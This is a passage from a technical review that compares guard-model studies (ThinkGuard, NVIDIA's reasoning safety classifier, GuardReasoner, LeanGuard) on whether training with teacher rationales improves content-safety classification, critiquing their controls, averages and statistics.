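| Test set | F1, label only | F1, ThinkGuard | AUPRC, label only | AUPRC, ThinkGuard |
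|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.7 | 82.3 | 91.0 | 91.2 |
| ToxicChat | 56.0 | 63.5 | 59.1 | 65.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 75.6 | 75.4 | 80.9 | 79.5 |
| WildGuardMix | 73.8 | 78.7 | 76.2 | 80.5 |
| Average, as reported | 72.3 | 74.8 | 76.8 | 79.1 |

(ThinkGuard's four F1 scores actually average 75.0.)

The rationales did not improve F1 on BeaverTails, the source of the training data, or on OpenAI Moderation. The whole improvement in the average comes from ToxicChat, a set of conversations between users and a chatbot, and WildGuardMix, which includes prompts written to get past safety filters. AUPRC also rose on both, so ThinkGuard got better at ranking harmful items above harmless ones, rather than just flagging more or fewer items.

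A gain on unfamiliar data and none on familiar data is roughly what the hopeful hypothesis predicts. As in the toxicity experiments, though, a new dataset is only a rough substitute for a new policy. ThinkGuard takes the list of harm categories as part of its input, and users can supply their own list, according to the model card on Hugging Face's *ThinkGuard* page. Wen and colleagues credit both students with adapting to different guidelines, but only in a table of ticks and crosses, without scores. If every training item came with the BeaverTails list, as seems likely, either student could have learned to ignore the list.

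The figures in the abstract are much larger. Wen and colleagues report there that ThinkGuard improves on Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails by 16.1 points in accuracy and 27.0 points in macro F1. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the separate harm categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

| Model | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, no further training | 65.2 | 49.4 |
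| Label-only student | 79.1 | 75.4 |
| ThinkGuard | 81.2 | 76.4 |

Nearly all of that comes from the labels. The rationales account for 2.1 points of accuracy and one point of macro F1. ThinkGuard also showed large gains, beating Llama Guard 3 by 10 points on harmful prompts and 14 on harmful responses, but Liu and colleagues had no label-only version to compare it with. WildGuard, an older guard model that gives labels without explanations and was trained on different data, came within two points of ThinkGuard on both tasks.

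### More training data

Wen and colleagues also trained the two students on smaller samples of BeaverTails. They report that ThinkGuard was slightly ahead at 3,000 and 6,000 examples and that the gap widened beyond 9,000. They take this as a sign that explanations help a student learn more from additional data.

The final scores don't support this. With 15,000 examples, ThinkGuard was one point ahead of the label-only student in macro F1 and 1.4 points behind in F1. If ThinkGuard led in F1 on the small samples, the label-only student overtook it as the data grew. That would fit a different explanation, that rationales partly make up for a shortage of labels, as they did on the easier inference test in Hsieh and colleagues' experiments.

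The curve is also odd because the gains grew with more data, when one would expect them to shrink. Llama Guard 3, the starting point, had an F1 of 64.5. ThinkGuard reached 69.9 after 9,000 examples and 82.3 after 15,000, so the first 9,000 examples added about 5 points and the next 6,000 added about 12. A single unlucky run at 9,000 could explain this, but Wen and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars.

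Liu and colleagues' own guard model gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance between training runs. They trained it three times at each of three sizes, and the standard deviations of its F1 scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 points. If ThinkGuard varies by similar amounts, the gains of 7.5 points on ToxicChat and 4.9 on WildGuardMix are probably real, but the differences on BeaverTails could easily be noise. However, each of Liu and colleagues' scores pools several test sets, and results on a single test set will vary more.

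### Explanation first

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues reverse the order, so the student explains first and then classifies. The table gives results on BeaverTails, with the label-only student added for comparison.

| Training | Accuracy | F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 items, explanation first | 67.2 | 71.0 | 60.9 |
| 9,000 items, verdict first | 69.9 | 69.9 | 62.6 |
| 15,000 items, explanation first | 78.1 | 81.7 | 69.3 |
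| 15,000 items, verdict first (ThinkGuard) | 81.2 | 82.3 | 76.4 |
| 15,000 items, labels only | 79.1 | 83.7 | 75.4 |

With 15,000 items, the verdict-first student scored higher than the explanation-first student on all three measures, by 7.1 points in macro F1 but only 0.6 in F1. With 9,000 items, the explanation-first student had the higher F1, so ThinkGuard's claim that putting the verdict first is consistently better isn't quite right.

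The explanation-first student also did worse than the label-only student on every measure. Someone who trained only that version would have concluded that rationales harm a guard model, at least on familiar data. Wadhwa and colleagues also found that order mattered in question answering, where all three of their students did better on all three datasets when the rationale came after the answer rather than before it.

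Reasoning first doesn't hurt every model. When Wen and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, with no extra training, its average F1 over the four test sets rose from 64.4 to 71.2. A likely explanation is that GPT-4o's reasoning is reliable enough to improve its verdicts, while an 8-billion-parameter student has only just learned to imitate rationales and reasons less reliably. The appendix can't confirm this, because the order of the training text changes what the student learns as well as how it answers.

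### Other reasons for the gain

The rationales may have helped on ToxicChat and WildGuardMix through regularisation, which means keeping a model from fitting its training set too closely, without teaching the student anything about reading a policy. The training made four passes over the data, enough for a label-only student to start learning quirks of the BeaverTails annotators. Writing an explanation for each item might prevent some of that. This would slightly reduce performance on BeaverTails and improve it elsewhere, which is close to what happened. A label-only student trained for fewer passes might have done just as well.

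Llama Guard 3's scores before this training only partly support that idea. Training on labels alone lowered F1 on OpenAI Moderation from 77.2 to 75.6, a mild sign of overfitting, but ThinkGuard's score fell just as far. On ToxicChat, where ThinkGuard had its biggest advantage, label-only training raised F1 from 43.4 to 56.0, so any overfitting there did not prevent a large improvement.

ThinkGuard also had far more text to learn from, perhaps 60 times as many target tokens for the same number of labels. Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether more tokens alone help by giving GPT-2 meaningless filler tokens in place of rationales. Its scores rose with up to about 11 filler tokens, then levelled off and eventually fell, and never reached its scores with real rationales. This suggests that content matters, although the filler came before the answer, whereas ThinkGuard's rationales come after it.

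But the reasoning may not be the part of the content that matters. When Wadhwa and colleagues blanked out random words in rationales placed after the answer, some of the benefit remained until more than about 60% of the words were gone. The sample explanation on ThinkGuard's model card begins by repeating the names of the harm categories that the student has just listed. Rationales like that could help a student connect certain kinds of content with certain categories, and might do so nearly as well with their words in random order. Wen and colleagues could have tested this easily by training a student on shuffled rationales, but they didn't.

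The scoring also complicates the pattern. According to the model card, F1 on BeaverTails takes the harm categories into account, while on the other three datasets it depends only on the "safe" or "unsafe" verdict, so the average mixes two measures. BeaverTails differs from the other datasets in being both familiar and harder to score well on, so ThinkGuard might have beaten the control there too if only the verdict had counted. This scoring difference can't explain the gains on ToxicChat and WildGuardMix, where both students faced the same test. But it makes ThinkGuard's results on BeaverTails hard to compare with WildGuard's, because WildGuard doesn't name categories and needed only the right verdict.

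### A fare dodger and a label that doesn't fit

Wen and colleagues warn that if the rationales are incomplete or don't match the safety guidelines, the student may inherit their biases or inconsistencies. Zhang and colleagues' filter for disagreement with the human label doesn't protect against this here, because the teachers had already seen that label.

One of the printed outputs from the DeepSeek model concerns an exchange in which a user asks how to get on a subway without paying and the chatbot describes two ways of doing it. The rationale starts from an assessment that the exchange is unsafe under "violence, aiding and abetting, incitement". It then identifies fare dodging as a kind of theft that would belong under financial crime, but instead of questioning the category, it justifies it by suggesting that a fare dodger might resist when caught and that things could escalate. Wen and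 colleagues criticise this output for its length and the cost of generating it. The bigger problem is that it teaches a student model a link between unpaid fares and violence. "Unsafe" is a reasonable verdict and "aiding and abetting" is a fair description, but the teacher made up that link to account for the rest of the label.

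## NVIDIA's comparison on familiar and unfamiliar policies

Wen and colleagues tested ThinkGuard and its control on new datasets, but not on a new policy. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) at NVIDIA trained one student on labels alone and another on labels with rationales, then tested both on policies that weren't in the training data.

Both students started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Meta, and trained on WildGuardMix. The dataset's labels record whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the chatbot refused. The teacher, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter R1, was given the policy, the conversation and the correct labels, so its rationales are answer-conditioned. The researchers told R1 not to mention the labels, and they filtered out rationales that mentioned them or were repetitive or rambling.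 Peng and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of instruction can hide the label's influence without removing it.

Unlike ThinkGuard, the rationale-trained student writes its rationale before its verdict. The students in the main comparison therefore differ in both their training data and how they answer. NVIDIA also trained students that can answer with or without writing a rationale first, which helps separate the two effects.

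The table gives F1 for the harmful class on a scale from 0 to 1, so a "point" below means 0.01. The standard column averages nine scores from seven public datasets. The last column averages scores on the new policies, which come from two tests, DynaGuardrail and CoSA.

| Llama student | Standard | DynaGuardrail | CoSA | All new policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.774 | 0.746 | 0.822 | 0.788 |
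| Labels only | 0.832 | 0.871 | 0.818 | 0.845 |
| Rationales, full training set | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.878 |
| Rationales, 5,000 examples | 0.842 | 0.879 | 0.862 | 0.871 |
| Rationales, 500 examples | 0.828 | 0.870 | 0.860 | 0.864 |
| One-sentence rationales | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.837 | 0.854 |

With the full training set, rationales added 0.9 points on the standard benchmarks and 3.3 on the new policies, which is the pattern the hopeful hypothesis predicts.

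Two tests account for the whole standard gain. F1 rose from 0.724 to 0.793 on prompts from OpenAI Moderation, and from 0.879 to 0.938 on responses from XSTest, a dataset for catching overcautious models. The other seven scores fell slightly on average. On WildGuardMix's own test set, the rationale-trained student did no better on prompts and 1.4 points better on responses. ThinkGuard also gained on unfamiliar data, but its gains were on ToxicChat and WildGuardMix rather than OpenAI Moderation.

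### Two tests with new policies

DynaGuardrail comes from the company DynamoAI, where O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues used it to test small classifiers in *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025). Its four policies forbid unsafe discussions, financial advice, tax advice and prompt injection (text that tries to override a chatbot's instructions). A compliance officer and annotators who knew the policies labelled the prompts by hand. NVIDIA's tables shorten the name to "Dynaguard", but *DynaGuard* (2025) is a different project that trains its own guard model.

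The DynaGuardrail policy on unsafe discussions bans violence, hate, crime and self-harm, much like the list of harms in WildGuardMix. The policy on financial advice is less familiar because it forbids questions, such as which shares to buy, that are harmless under the WildGuardMix list.

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) introduced the CoSA test, which measures whether a chatbot can follow the safety rules of different organisations. It has five policies with 40 prompts each. One policy, a game developer's, permits slurs, threats and graphic fights, including blood and dead bodies, but not severed limbs. It also permits hateful content about a nationality if the story involves a conflict between countries, but bans hateful content about religion, ethnicity or race.

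This policy contradicts the WildGuardMix list, which treats hate speech and violence as harms. Suppose a game writer asks for a scene in which a soldier calls the people of an enemy country vermin. A student that applies the rules from its training would flag the request, but the policy allows it. If the soldier insulted the enemy's religion instead, the policy would forbid the scene. The student has to use the details of the policy to distinguish the two requests.

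A children's publisher in the Arab world forbids some content that the training list allows, such as a story about a character who smokes to relax. Most guard models would allow that story. The remaining policies belong to a public prosecutor's office, a language-learning service and a film producer. Some CoSA prompts mix allowed and forbidden requests, and Sreedhar and colleagues don't explain how they labelled those.

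Both students seem to have received the policy as part of their input. WildGuard, whose prompt has no place for a policy, scored 0.688 on the new policies, compared with 0.845 for the label-only student. The comparison is rough because WildGuard starts from a different base model, but having the policy in the input appears to matter far more than training on rationales.

### CoSA carries the gain

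The scores for each policy show how uneven the improvement was.

| Test | Policy | Labels only | With rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuardrail | Financial advice | 0.836 | 0.855 |
| DynaGuardrail | Unsafe discussions | 0.907 | 0.888 |
| DynaGuardrail | Prompt injection | 0.920 | 0.890 |
| DynaGuardrail | Tax advice | 0.875 | 0.871 |
| CoSA | Game developer | 0.720 | 0.865 |
| CoSA | Public prosecutor | 0.733 | 0.788 |
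| CoSA | Children's publisher | 0.850 | 0.947 |
| CoSA | Language learning | 0.979 | 0.973 |
| CoSA | Film producer | 0.808 | 0.839 |

Training on rationales raised the average on CoSA by 6.4 points and the reported average on DynaGuardrail by 0.5. The DynaGuardrail gain is doubtful because the label-only student's four scores average about 0.885, not the 0.871 that NVIDIA reports. The reported average for the rationale-trained student is correct. If the individual scores are right, rationales lowered performance on DynaGuardrail by almost a point, and the entire gain came from CoSA.

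Sreedhar and colleagues explain the small effect on DynaGuardrail by its overlap with the training policy. This makes sense for unsafe discussions and prompt injection, but not for tax advice, where rationales didn't help either, even though the topic isn't on the WildGuardMix list. A simpler explanation is that a ban on tax advice is easy to apply, because the student only has to recognise the topic, which doesn't require reasoning. About three quarters of the gain on CoSA came from the game developer and the children's publisher, whose policies have detailed permissions or long lists of unusual bans.

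Training on labels alone raised the DynaGuardrail score by more than 12 points but barely changed the CoSA score, which was 0.822 before any training and 0.818 after. The label-only student became much better at recognising forbidden content but showed no measurable improvement on policies that reverse the usual rules.

### Training or writing

For dual-mode training, Sreedhar and colleagues randomly split the training set in half and removed the rationales from one half, leaving only the labels. They put a marker in front of each item to indicate which kind of answer the student should give. After training, the operator can use the same marker to have the rationale-trained student answer directly or write a rationale first, with the same weights.

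The difference in results between the label-only student and the dual-mode student answering directly is the effect of training on rationales. The effect of writing a rationale at run time is the difference between the dual-mode student's results with and without one. NVIDIA repeated the experiment on Gemma-3-4B, a smaller model from Google, and put the results in an appendix. The table includes the results for both models.

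| Model and test | Labels only | Dual mode, direct | Dual mode, writing | Rationales only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, standard | 0.832 | 0.847 | 0.846 | 0.841 |
| Llama 8B, DynaGuardrail | 0.871 | 0.877 | 0.870 | 0.876 |
| Llama 8B, CoSA | 0.818 | 0.832 | 0.865 | 0.882 |
| Llama 8B, all new policies | 0.845 | 0.855 | 0.868 | 0.878 |
| Gemma 4B, standard | 0.807 | 0.816 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| Gemma 4B, DynaGuardrail | 0.844 | 0.865 | 0.829 | 0.830 |
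| Gemma 4B, CoSA | 0.818 | 0.797 | 0.842 | 0.837 |
| Gemma 4B, all new policies | 0.831 | 0.831 | 0.835 | 0.834 |

For Llama on the standard benchmarks, training on rationales improved results by 1.5 points, and having the model write rationales when classifying added nothing. An operator with an ordinary policy could therefore get the full benefit without the delay. The gain is good evidence that training on rationales helps, because the dual-mode student saw the same labels as its control and answered in the same format.

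On the new policies, training on rationales added 1.0 point, and writing them added another 1.3. The student that trained on rationales for every item scored a further 1.0 point above the dual-mode student. That difference could reflect the larger number of rationales, but it is also small enough to be chance.

On CoSA alone, writing a rationale before the verdict added 3.3 points, while training on rationales added 1.4, which is only about three verdicts in a test of 200 prompts. A student that writes first can find the clause that permits slurs before it decides, whereas one that answers directly has to identify that clause and override its training in a single step.

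### The smaller model

Rationales improved Gemma's standard score more than its score on new policies. The standard score rose from 0.807 to 0.830, more than twice the gain for Llama, while the score on new policies rose only from 0.831 to 0.834. On the game developer's policy, Gemma gained about one point, compared with 14.5 for Llama. Sreedhar and colleagues nevertheless describe the Gemma experiment as confirming the Llama results, with the largest benefits on custom policies.

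The overall change was small, but F1 on individual policies moved substantially in both directions. With rationales, Gemma's F1 rose from 0.826 to 0.916 on prompt injection and fell from 0.874 to 0.745 on tax advice. Writing a rationale before answering caused most of that fall, since the dual-mode student, using the same weights, scored 0.874 on tax advice when it answered directly and 0.729 when it wrote first.

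One possible reason is that a question about tax is harmless by ordinary standards. A small student imitating R1 may consider whether the question could hurt anyone, conclude that it couldn't, and pass it, although the policy forbids the topic outright. In that case, the rationale would lead the student to apply the rules it learned in training instead of the policy. This is a guess, since NVIDIA doesn't print the failed rationales, and false alarms could also have lowered F1.

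Writing a rationale raised both models' CoSA scores, by 3.3 and 4.5 points, and lowered their reported DynaGuardrail scores, by 0.7 and 3.6 points. When the models did not write rationales, training on them raised Llama's CoSA score slightly and lowered Gemma's by 2.1 points. So the evidence that training on rationales helps a student follow a new policy is weak. There is somewhat better evidence that writing them helps with complicated policies.

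The gain on the standard benchmarks also splits differently for Gemma than for Llama. Training on rationales added 0.9 points for Gemma and writing them added 1.4, whereas writing them added nothing for Llama. An operator can't assume that one model's split will hold for another.

### Shorter rationales

R1's rationales averaged 15 sentences, or about 300 tokens. Sreedhar and colleagues had R1 shorten them to fixed lengths between one and ten sentences, then trained a new student on each version. Length made almost no difference on the standard benchmarks. The student trained on one-sentence rationales of about 15 tokens scored 0.841, the same as the student trained on full rationales.

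On the new policies, the student trained on one-sentence rationales scored 0.854, compared with 0.878 for the student trained on full rationales. The whole loss came from CoSA, where F1 fell from 0.882 to 0.837. On the children's publisher's policy, the one-sentence student scored the same as the label-only student. One sentence may be enough to name a forbidden topic but too short to work through a ban, a permission and an exception to the permission. On the prosecutor's policy, however, the one-sentence student beat the full-rationale student by 2.7 points.

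This experiment can't show whether long rationales help by teaching the student more or by giving it more room to reason, because a student trained on one-sentence rationales also writes one-sentence rationales. The dual-mode result suggests that the room to reason matters. The dual-mode student scored 0.855 on the new policies when answering directly, as good as the one-sentence student's score when writing a rationale.

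Gemma scored higher overall on the new policies when trained on one-sentence rationales (0.840) than on full rationales (0.834). With one-sentence rationales, it did worse on CoSA but avoided the losses on DynaGuardrail, which fits the idea that long rationales give a small student more chances to make mistakes.

### Fewer examples

A student trained on a random 5,000 examples with rationales did as well on the standard benchmarks as one trained on the full set with rationales, and better than one trained on the full set with labels alone. Sreedhar and colleagues conclude that students need much less data when they train on rationales. However, their tables don't include a student trained on 5,000 examples with labels alone, which might also have done as well as the label-only student trained on the full set.

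The result for 500 examples is much less dependable than the result for 5,000. When the researchers trained students on four random samples of 500 examples, the average standard score was 0.746, far below the 0.828 in the main results and below the 0.774 that Llama scored without further training. With four random samples of 5,000 examples, the average was 0.840.

Adding a different kind of data helped more than adding extra examples of the same kind. The researchers added 1,080 dialogues, again with rationales from R1, to the student's 5,000 training examples. Each chatbot in these dialogues has its own instructions about allowed topics, so the student sees many sets of rules, an idea that CoPE takes further. The CoSA score rose from 0.862 to 0.909, the highest in the study. NVIDIA didn't train a label-only student on these dialogues, so the rationales may have contributed little to the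 improvement.

### How much could be chance

Students that write rationales sample their words at random, so the same student can reach different verdicts on the same prompt. Sreedhar and colleagues ran every test four times and averaged the scores. For the student with full rationales, the standard deviation across the four runs was 0.002 on the standard benchmarks, 0.006 on DynaGuardrail and 0.020 on CoSA. In a related check, a guard model judged each prompt in the training data four times and was right all four times on 85% of the prompts.

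These figures cover only the randomness in writing. They don't measure how scores would change if NVIDIA trained the same student again, or if CoSA had different prompts. They also exclude the label-only student. The four random samples of 5,000 examples give a partial idea of variation between training runs. The standard deviation was 0.005 on the standard benchmarks, but the researchers didn't report one for new policies.

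CoSA's small size is the bigger problem. If about half of its 200 prompts break their policy, the gain of 6.4 points comes from roughly 15 verdicts. The gain probably isn't just luck in the choice of prompts, but it's too small to support conclusions about individual policies. The improvement of 14.5 points on the game developer's policy comes from roughly five to ten of its 40 prompts.

### The cost of writing

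Sreedhar and colleagues measured speed on eight A100 graphics processors that handled many requests at once. Students that answered directly took 0.019 seconds per item. One-sentence rationales increased the time by 35%, to about 0.026 seconds, and full rationales increased it by 171%, to about 0.051 seconds.

These are averages for a busy server. A single user waits longer because the student must generate about 300 tokens before its verdict. ThinkGuard avoids this wait by putting its verdict first. NVIDIA suggests answering directly when the policy is the one used in training and writing rationales when the policy is new.

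### The released model

NVIDIA turned the research into a product in November 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview*, the model builds on Gemma-3-4B and was trained on about 36,000 examples from NVIDIA's safety dataset and the dialogues about allowed topics. NVIDIA names Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as the teacher, which was given the labels and explained them, though another part of the overview also lists DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The student was trained on one-sentence versions of the rationales. That length had been the weaker choice for Llama on new policies but the better one for Gemma.

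The operator puts the policy in the model's prompt and ends the prompt with a short marker that turns reasoning on or off. With reasoning on, the model writes one sentence of reasoning before giving its verdicts on the user's prompt and the response. The sample configuration in NVIDIA's *Deploy Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B* has reasoning off. The guide also shows how to replace the entire policy, for instance with rules for an electronics shop's chatbot. An operator who replaces the policy but leaves reasoning off will get direct verdicts, even though NVIDIA recommends reasoning in that situation.

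In June 2026, NVIDIA merged the custom-policy feature into a newer guard model that also reads images and handles 12 languages. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) names two larger Qwen models as teachers and gives scores for each policy with reasoning on and off. The table shows the averages of these scores beside the results for the 2025 model.

| Model | Reasoning | DynaGuardrail | CoSA |
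|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Reasoning 4B (2025) | Off | 0.870 | 0.846 |
| Nemotron Reasoning 4B (2025) | On | 0.876 | 0.862 |
| Nemotron 3.5 (2026) | Off | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Nemotron 3.5 (2026) | On | 0.87 | 0.83 |

For the 2025 model, reasoning raised the overall score on new policies from 0.857 to 0.868 and lowered the standard score from 0.848 to 0.842. For the 2026 model, reasoning made no difference overall. F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.83 on the game developer's policy and fell from 0.86 to 0.73 on the film producer's. Each policy had 40 prompts, so either change could be largely due to chance. Better teachers haven't made the advantage of writing rationales any clearer. NVIDIA released no label-only version of either model, so these scores don't measure the effect of training on rationales.

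The sample rationale for the 2026 model suggests that some of what the model writes has little to do with the policy. A user asks about supplements for lowering cholesterol, under a policy that allows general health advice. The model judges the request in a few short sentences, and most of its rationale is about which lines its answer should contain.

No outside group has yet checked the results on new policies. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with NVIDIA, tested the 2025 model in both modes and the 2026 model in several settings on 7,232 prompts. It used only standard safety datasets, and it lists policies supplied at run time as something future benchmarks should test.

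## GuardReasoner, and its training repeated without the rationales

NVIDIA's rationale-trained student beat its label-only control by less than a point on standard benchmarks. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reported gains of 6 to 16 points from a similar design. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who built REALGUARD.) In June 2026, the developers of the guard model LeanGuard trained students on GuardReasoner's data with and without the rationales and found no gain from including them.

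### Reasoning steps for known labels

Liu and colleagues took 127,544 conversations from four public datasets. About two thirds came from WildGuardMix, and the rest from BeaverTails, ToxicChat and NVIDIA's Aegis. Each conversation has a user's prompt and a chatbot's response, and the student decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the chatbot refused.

The teacher, GPT-4o, received each conversation with the correct labels and wrote a total of 460,659 reasoning steps, between three and four per item. It was instructed to keep each step as small as possible, keep the reasoning consistent with the result, and finish with the labels it had been given. The rationales are therefore answer-conditioned, and the instructions gave GPT-4o no way to dispute a label.

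The students, Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, learned to write the rationale before the three labels. Their instructions describe the three tasks but contain no policy. GuardReasoner therefore learns one fixed definition of harm from its training data, and an operator can't give it a new rule, such as the exception for reported insults.

The smallest student trained to write rationales produced about 254 tokens per conversation, compared with about 19 for a label-only student of the same size. On a server handling many conversations at once, the average time per conversation was 26.6 milliseconds with rationales and 8.4 milliseconds with labels alone.

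### Training on hard items

Liu and colleagues then had the student judge each training item several times, with enough randomness that its rationales differed. They counted an item as hard if some verdicts were right and others wrong. To find more hard items, they trained additional students on parts of the data and collected the items on which those students were inconsistent.

For each hard item, they paired a correct output with an incorrect one and trained the student to prefer the correct one. This method, direct preference optimisation, minimises the loss

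$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha \log \sigma(A - B)\big],$$

$$A = \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(r^{+}, y^{+} \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(r^{+}, y^{+} \mid x)}, \qquad B = \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(r^{-}, y^{-} \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(r^{-}, y^{-} \mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the conversation, $r^{+}$ and $y^{+}$ are the rationale and labels in the correct output, and $r^{-}$ and $y^{-}$ are those in the incorrect one. $P_\theta$ is the student in training and $P_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy. $A$ grows as the student's probability of writing the correct output rises relative to the reference copy's, and $B$ does the same for the incorrect output. The function $\sigma$ maps their difference to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the student can move from the reference copy. The weight $\alpha$ is above 1 for items the student usually got wrong and below 1 for items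 it usually got right.

The method can't use an item that the student gets wrong every time, because there is no correct output to prefer. If a student flags every post that quotes an insult, this stage won't correct this unless one of the additional students sometimes gets such posts right.

Like the filters in the toxicity experiments, it judges an output only by its labels, so it makes a bad explanation more likely if the verdict is right.

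The whole stage added 0.7 to 1.0 points to the average F1 at each model size. Most of the reported gain comes from the earlier training on GPT-4o's rationales.

### A weak control

Liu and colleagues ran an ablation to see what the rationales contributed. They trained two students without rationales, one on the labels from all four datasets and the other on the WildGuardMix labels alone. The table gives F1 on 13 benchmarks, grouped by task. The rationale-trained students in the table have not had the preference training.

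| Student and training | Prompts | Responses | Refusals | Average, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, WildGuardMix labels | 62.96 | 72.05 | 87.96 | 74.32 |
| 1B, all labels | 70.74 | 77.99 | 68.10 | 74.71 |
| 1B, all labels and rationales | 78.57 | 78.46 | 85.99 | 81.01 |
| 3B, WildGuardMix labels | 58.43 | 74.23 | 88.16 | 73.61 |
| 3B, all labels | 78.05 | 66.78 | 73.38 | 72.74 |
| 3B, all labels and rationales | 80.00 | 79.30 | 86.51 | 81.94 |
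| 8B, WildGuardMix labels | 74.29 | 74.74 | 87.65 | 78.89 |
| 8B, all labels | 66.13 | 79.75 | 56.57 | 67.48 |
| 8B, all labels and rationales | 80.35 | 80.03 | 89.64 | 83.34 |

The students trained on rationales had higher averages than the label-only students at every size. The 1B student trained on all labels actually averages 72.28, so its deficit is larger than reported. Strangely, the 8B label-only student did worse overall than the two smaller ones, though larger models usually do better and the rationale-trained students did improve with size.

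At each size, the student trained on all the labels nearly matched the rationale-trained student on one task but fell far behind on others. The 8B label-only student was 0.3 points behind on responses, 14 on prompts and 33 on refusals. Such uneven gaps look more like a fault in how the label-only students learned or answered than a general disadvantage of training on labels. A general disadvantage would probably produce more similar gaps across tasks.

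Refusal detection accounts for much of the gap. Students trained only on WildGuardMix labels scored about 88 on this task at every size, and adding labels from the other datasets lowered the score by 15 to 31 points. WildGuardMix records refusals, but BeaverTails, about a fifth of the data, was built to record harm. If the label-only training included items with missing or unreliable refusal labels, those students could have learned to classify refusals incorrectly. If the 1B label-only student had matched the refusal score of the one trained on WildGuardMix alone, the gap would have shrunk from 8.7 points to 2.1.

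WildGuard's score is another reason to doubt the control. WildGuard, a 7B model trained only on labels, averaged 81.96 in Liu and colleagues' tests, while their own 8B student, trained on WildGuardMix labels, scored 78.89. So label-only training on this kind of data can work better than it did in the ablation.

The comparisons in GuardReasoner's abstract are even weaker evidence about the effect of rationales. The finished 8B model beats Llama Guard 3 by 20.8 points, but more than half of that lead comes from refusal detection, whereas Llama Guard 3 is designed to judge safety. The model also beats its teacher, GPT-4o. The abstract gives that lead as 5.74 points, though the reported scores of 84.09 and 78.62 differ by 5.47. As with BD-LLM, a student trained with or without rationales can beat a prompted teacher because it has learned how the annotators label.

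### Relabelling the test items

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the rationales help people find mistakes in the benchmarks. Three annotators relabeled items that the 8B model had apparently got wrong, with the original label, the model's verdict and its explanation in view. Using the majority's labels raised the model's average F1 from 84.1 to 91.0.

Many of the original labels may well be wrong. However, an annotator may accept a verdict because the argument for it is fluent, and GuardReasoner had learned to write such arguments from a teacher model that justified whatever label it was given. To measure the influence of the explanations, a second group of annotators would have to judge the same items without them. Liu and colleagues also relabelled only items that counted against the model, so the new labels could hardly lower its score. They acknowledge that human agreement is a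 "crude proxy for explainability".

The exercise still helps in judging the other results. If about seven points of F1 depend on labels that people change on a second reading, a difference of a few tenths between two students means very little.

### The same corpus, labels only

The LeanGuard team trained pairs of students on GuardReasoner's corpus. Both students in each pair started from the same base model, but only one trained with the rationales. The team also trained LeanGuard itself, an encoder, which is a type of model that reads the whole text at once and returns a score for each label but doesn't write text. The table gives average F1.

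| Base model | Parameters | With rationales | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| Encoder (LeanGuard) | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

Removing the rationales barely changed Llama-3.2-1B's score and raised T5's by seven points. The smallest GuardReasoner was also built on Llama-3.2-1B, so the two projects' results can be compared directly. The rationale-trained student scored about the same in both, with 81.01 in Liu and colleagues' ablation and 81.35 here. The label-only student scored much lower in their ablation, at 72.28 (or 74.71, as reported), than it did here, at 81.42.

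A label-only control can easily score low because it was trained badly, but it is unlikely to score high by accident, so the higher label-only score is the better guide to what labels can do. GuardReasoner's ablation therefore shows only that rationales beat one weak way of training on labels.

The training settings may explain part of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues updated all of the model's weights and made three passes over the data. The LeanGuard team made one pass and trained only adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Heavier training might damage a label-only student more, and rationales might protect against that damage, as they may have done for ThinkGuard. But heavy training didn't hurt refusal detection when Liu and colleagues used WildGuardMix labels alone, so it can't be the only cause.

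After one pass, the rationale-trained Llama scored about as well as Liu and colleagues' version did after three, which suggests that one pass is enough for a student to learn to reason well. A longer run could still have helped the rationale-trained Llama more than the label-only student.

The measured difference of 0.07 points could also be due to chance. The encoder's average varied by 0.26 points between training runs, and if the Llama students vary about as much, the true difference could be perhaps half a point in either direction. Half a point is far below the gain in GuardReasoner's ablation, but the result doesn't rule out a gain as small as the one NVIDIA found on standard benchmarks.

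Small students can benefit from rationales despite T5's large loss here. Hsieh and colleagues' two-task training improved a T5 student of the same size that answered without writing a rationale first. The T5 student here had to write a usable rationale before answering, which a model with 220 million parameters often can't do.

The encoder also outperformed both Llama students, but the LeanGuard team acknowledges that this comparison doesn't separate the effect of architecture from that of the models' earlier training. Still, the encoder gives developers an alternative that costs about a hundredth as much to run as the reasoning guard and, in the team's test, caught far more harmful items at a 1% false positive rate.

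### The claim about 3 billion parameters

The LeanGuard team concludes that reasoning doesn't improve accuracy "on a fixed base, at both 1.24B and 3B". The evidence at 3B is weaker than this suggests. The team compares the score Liu and colleagues published for GuardReasoner 3B, 82.50, with 83.04 from one run of the encoder. The two models differ in architecture, size and earlier training as well as in the use of rationales. In its discussion, the team says its controlled comparison varies only the reasoning "on one base".

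Liu and colleagues trained a matched pair of students with 3 billion parameters, and the one trained on rationales scored nine points higher. That pair has the same weak control as the others, so it isn't good evidence for rationales either. The size at which a student starts to benefit, if there is one, remains uncertain. ThinkGuard and NVIDIA's larger student both have 8 billion parameters, and both gained a little on average.

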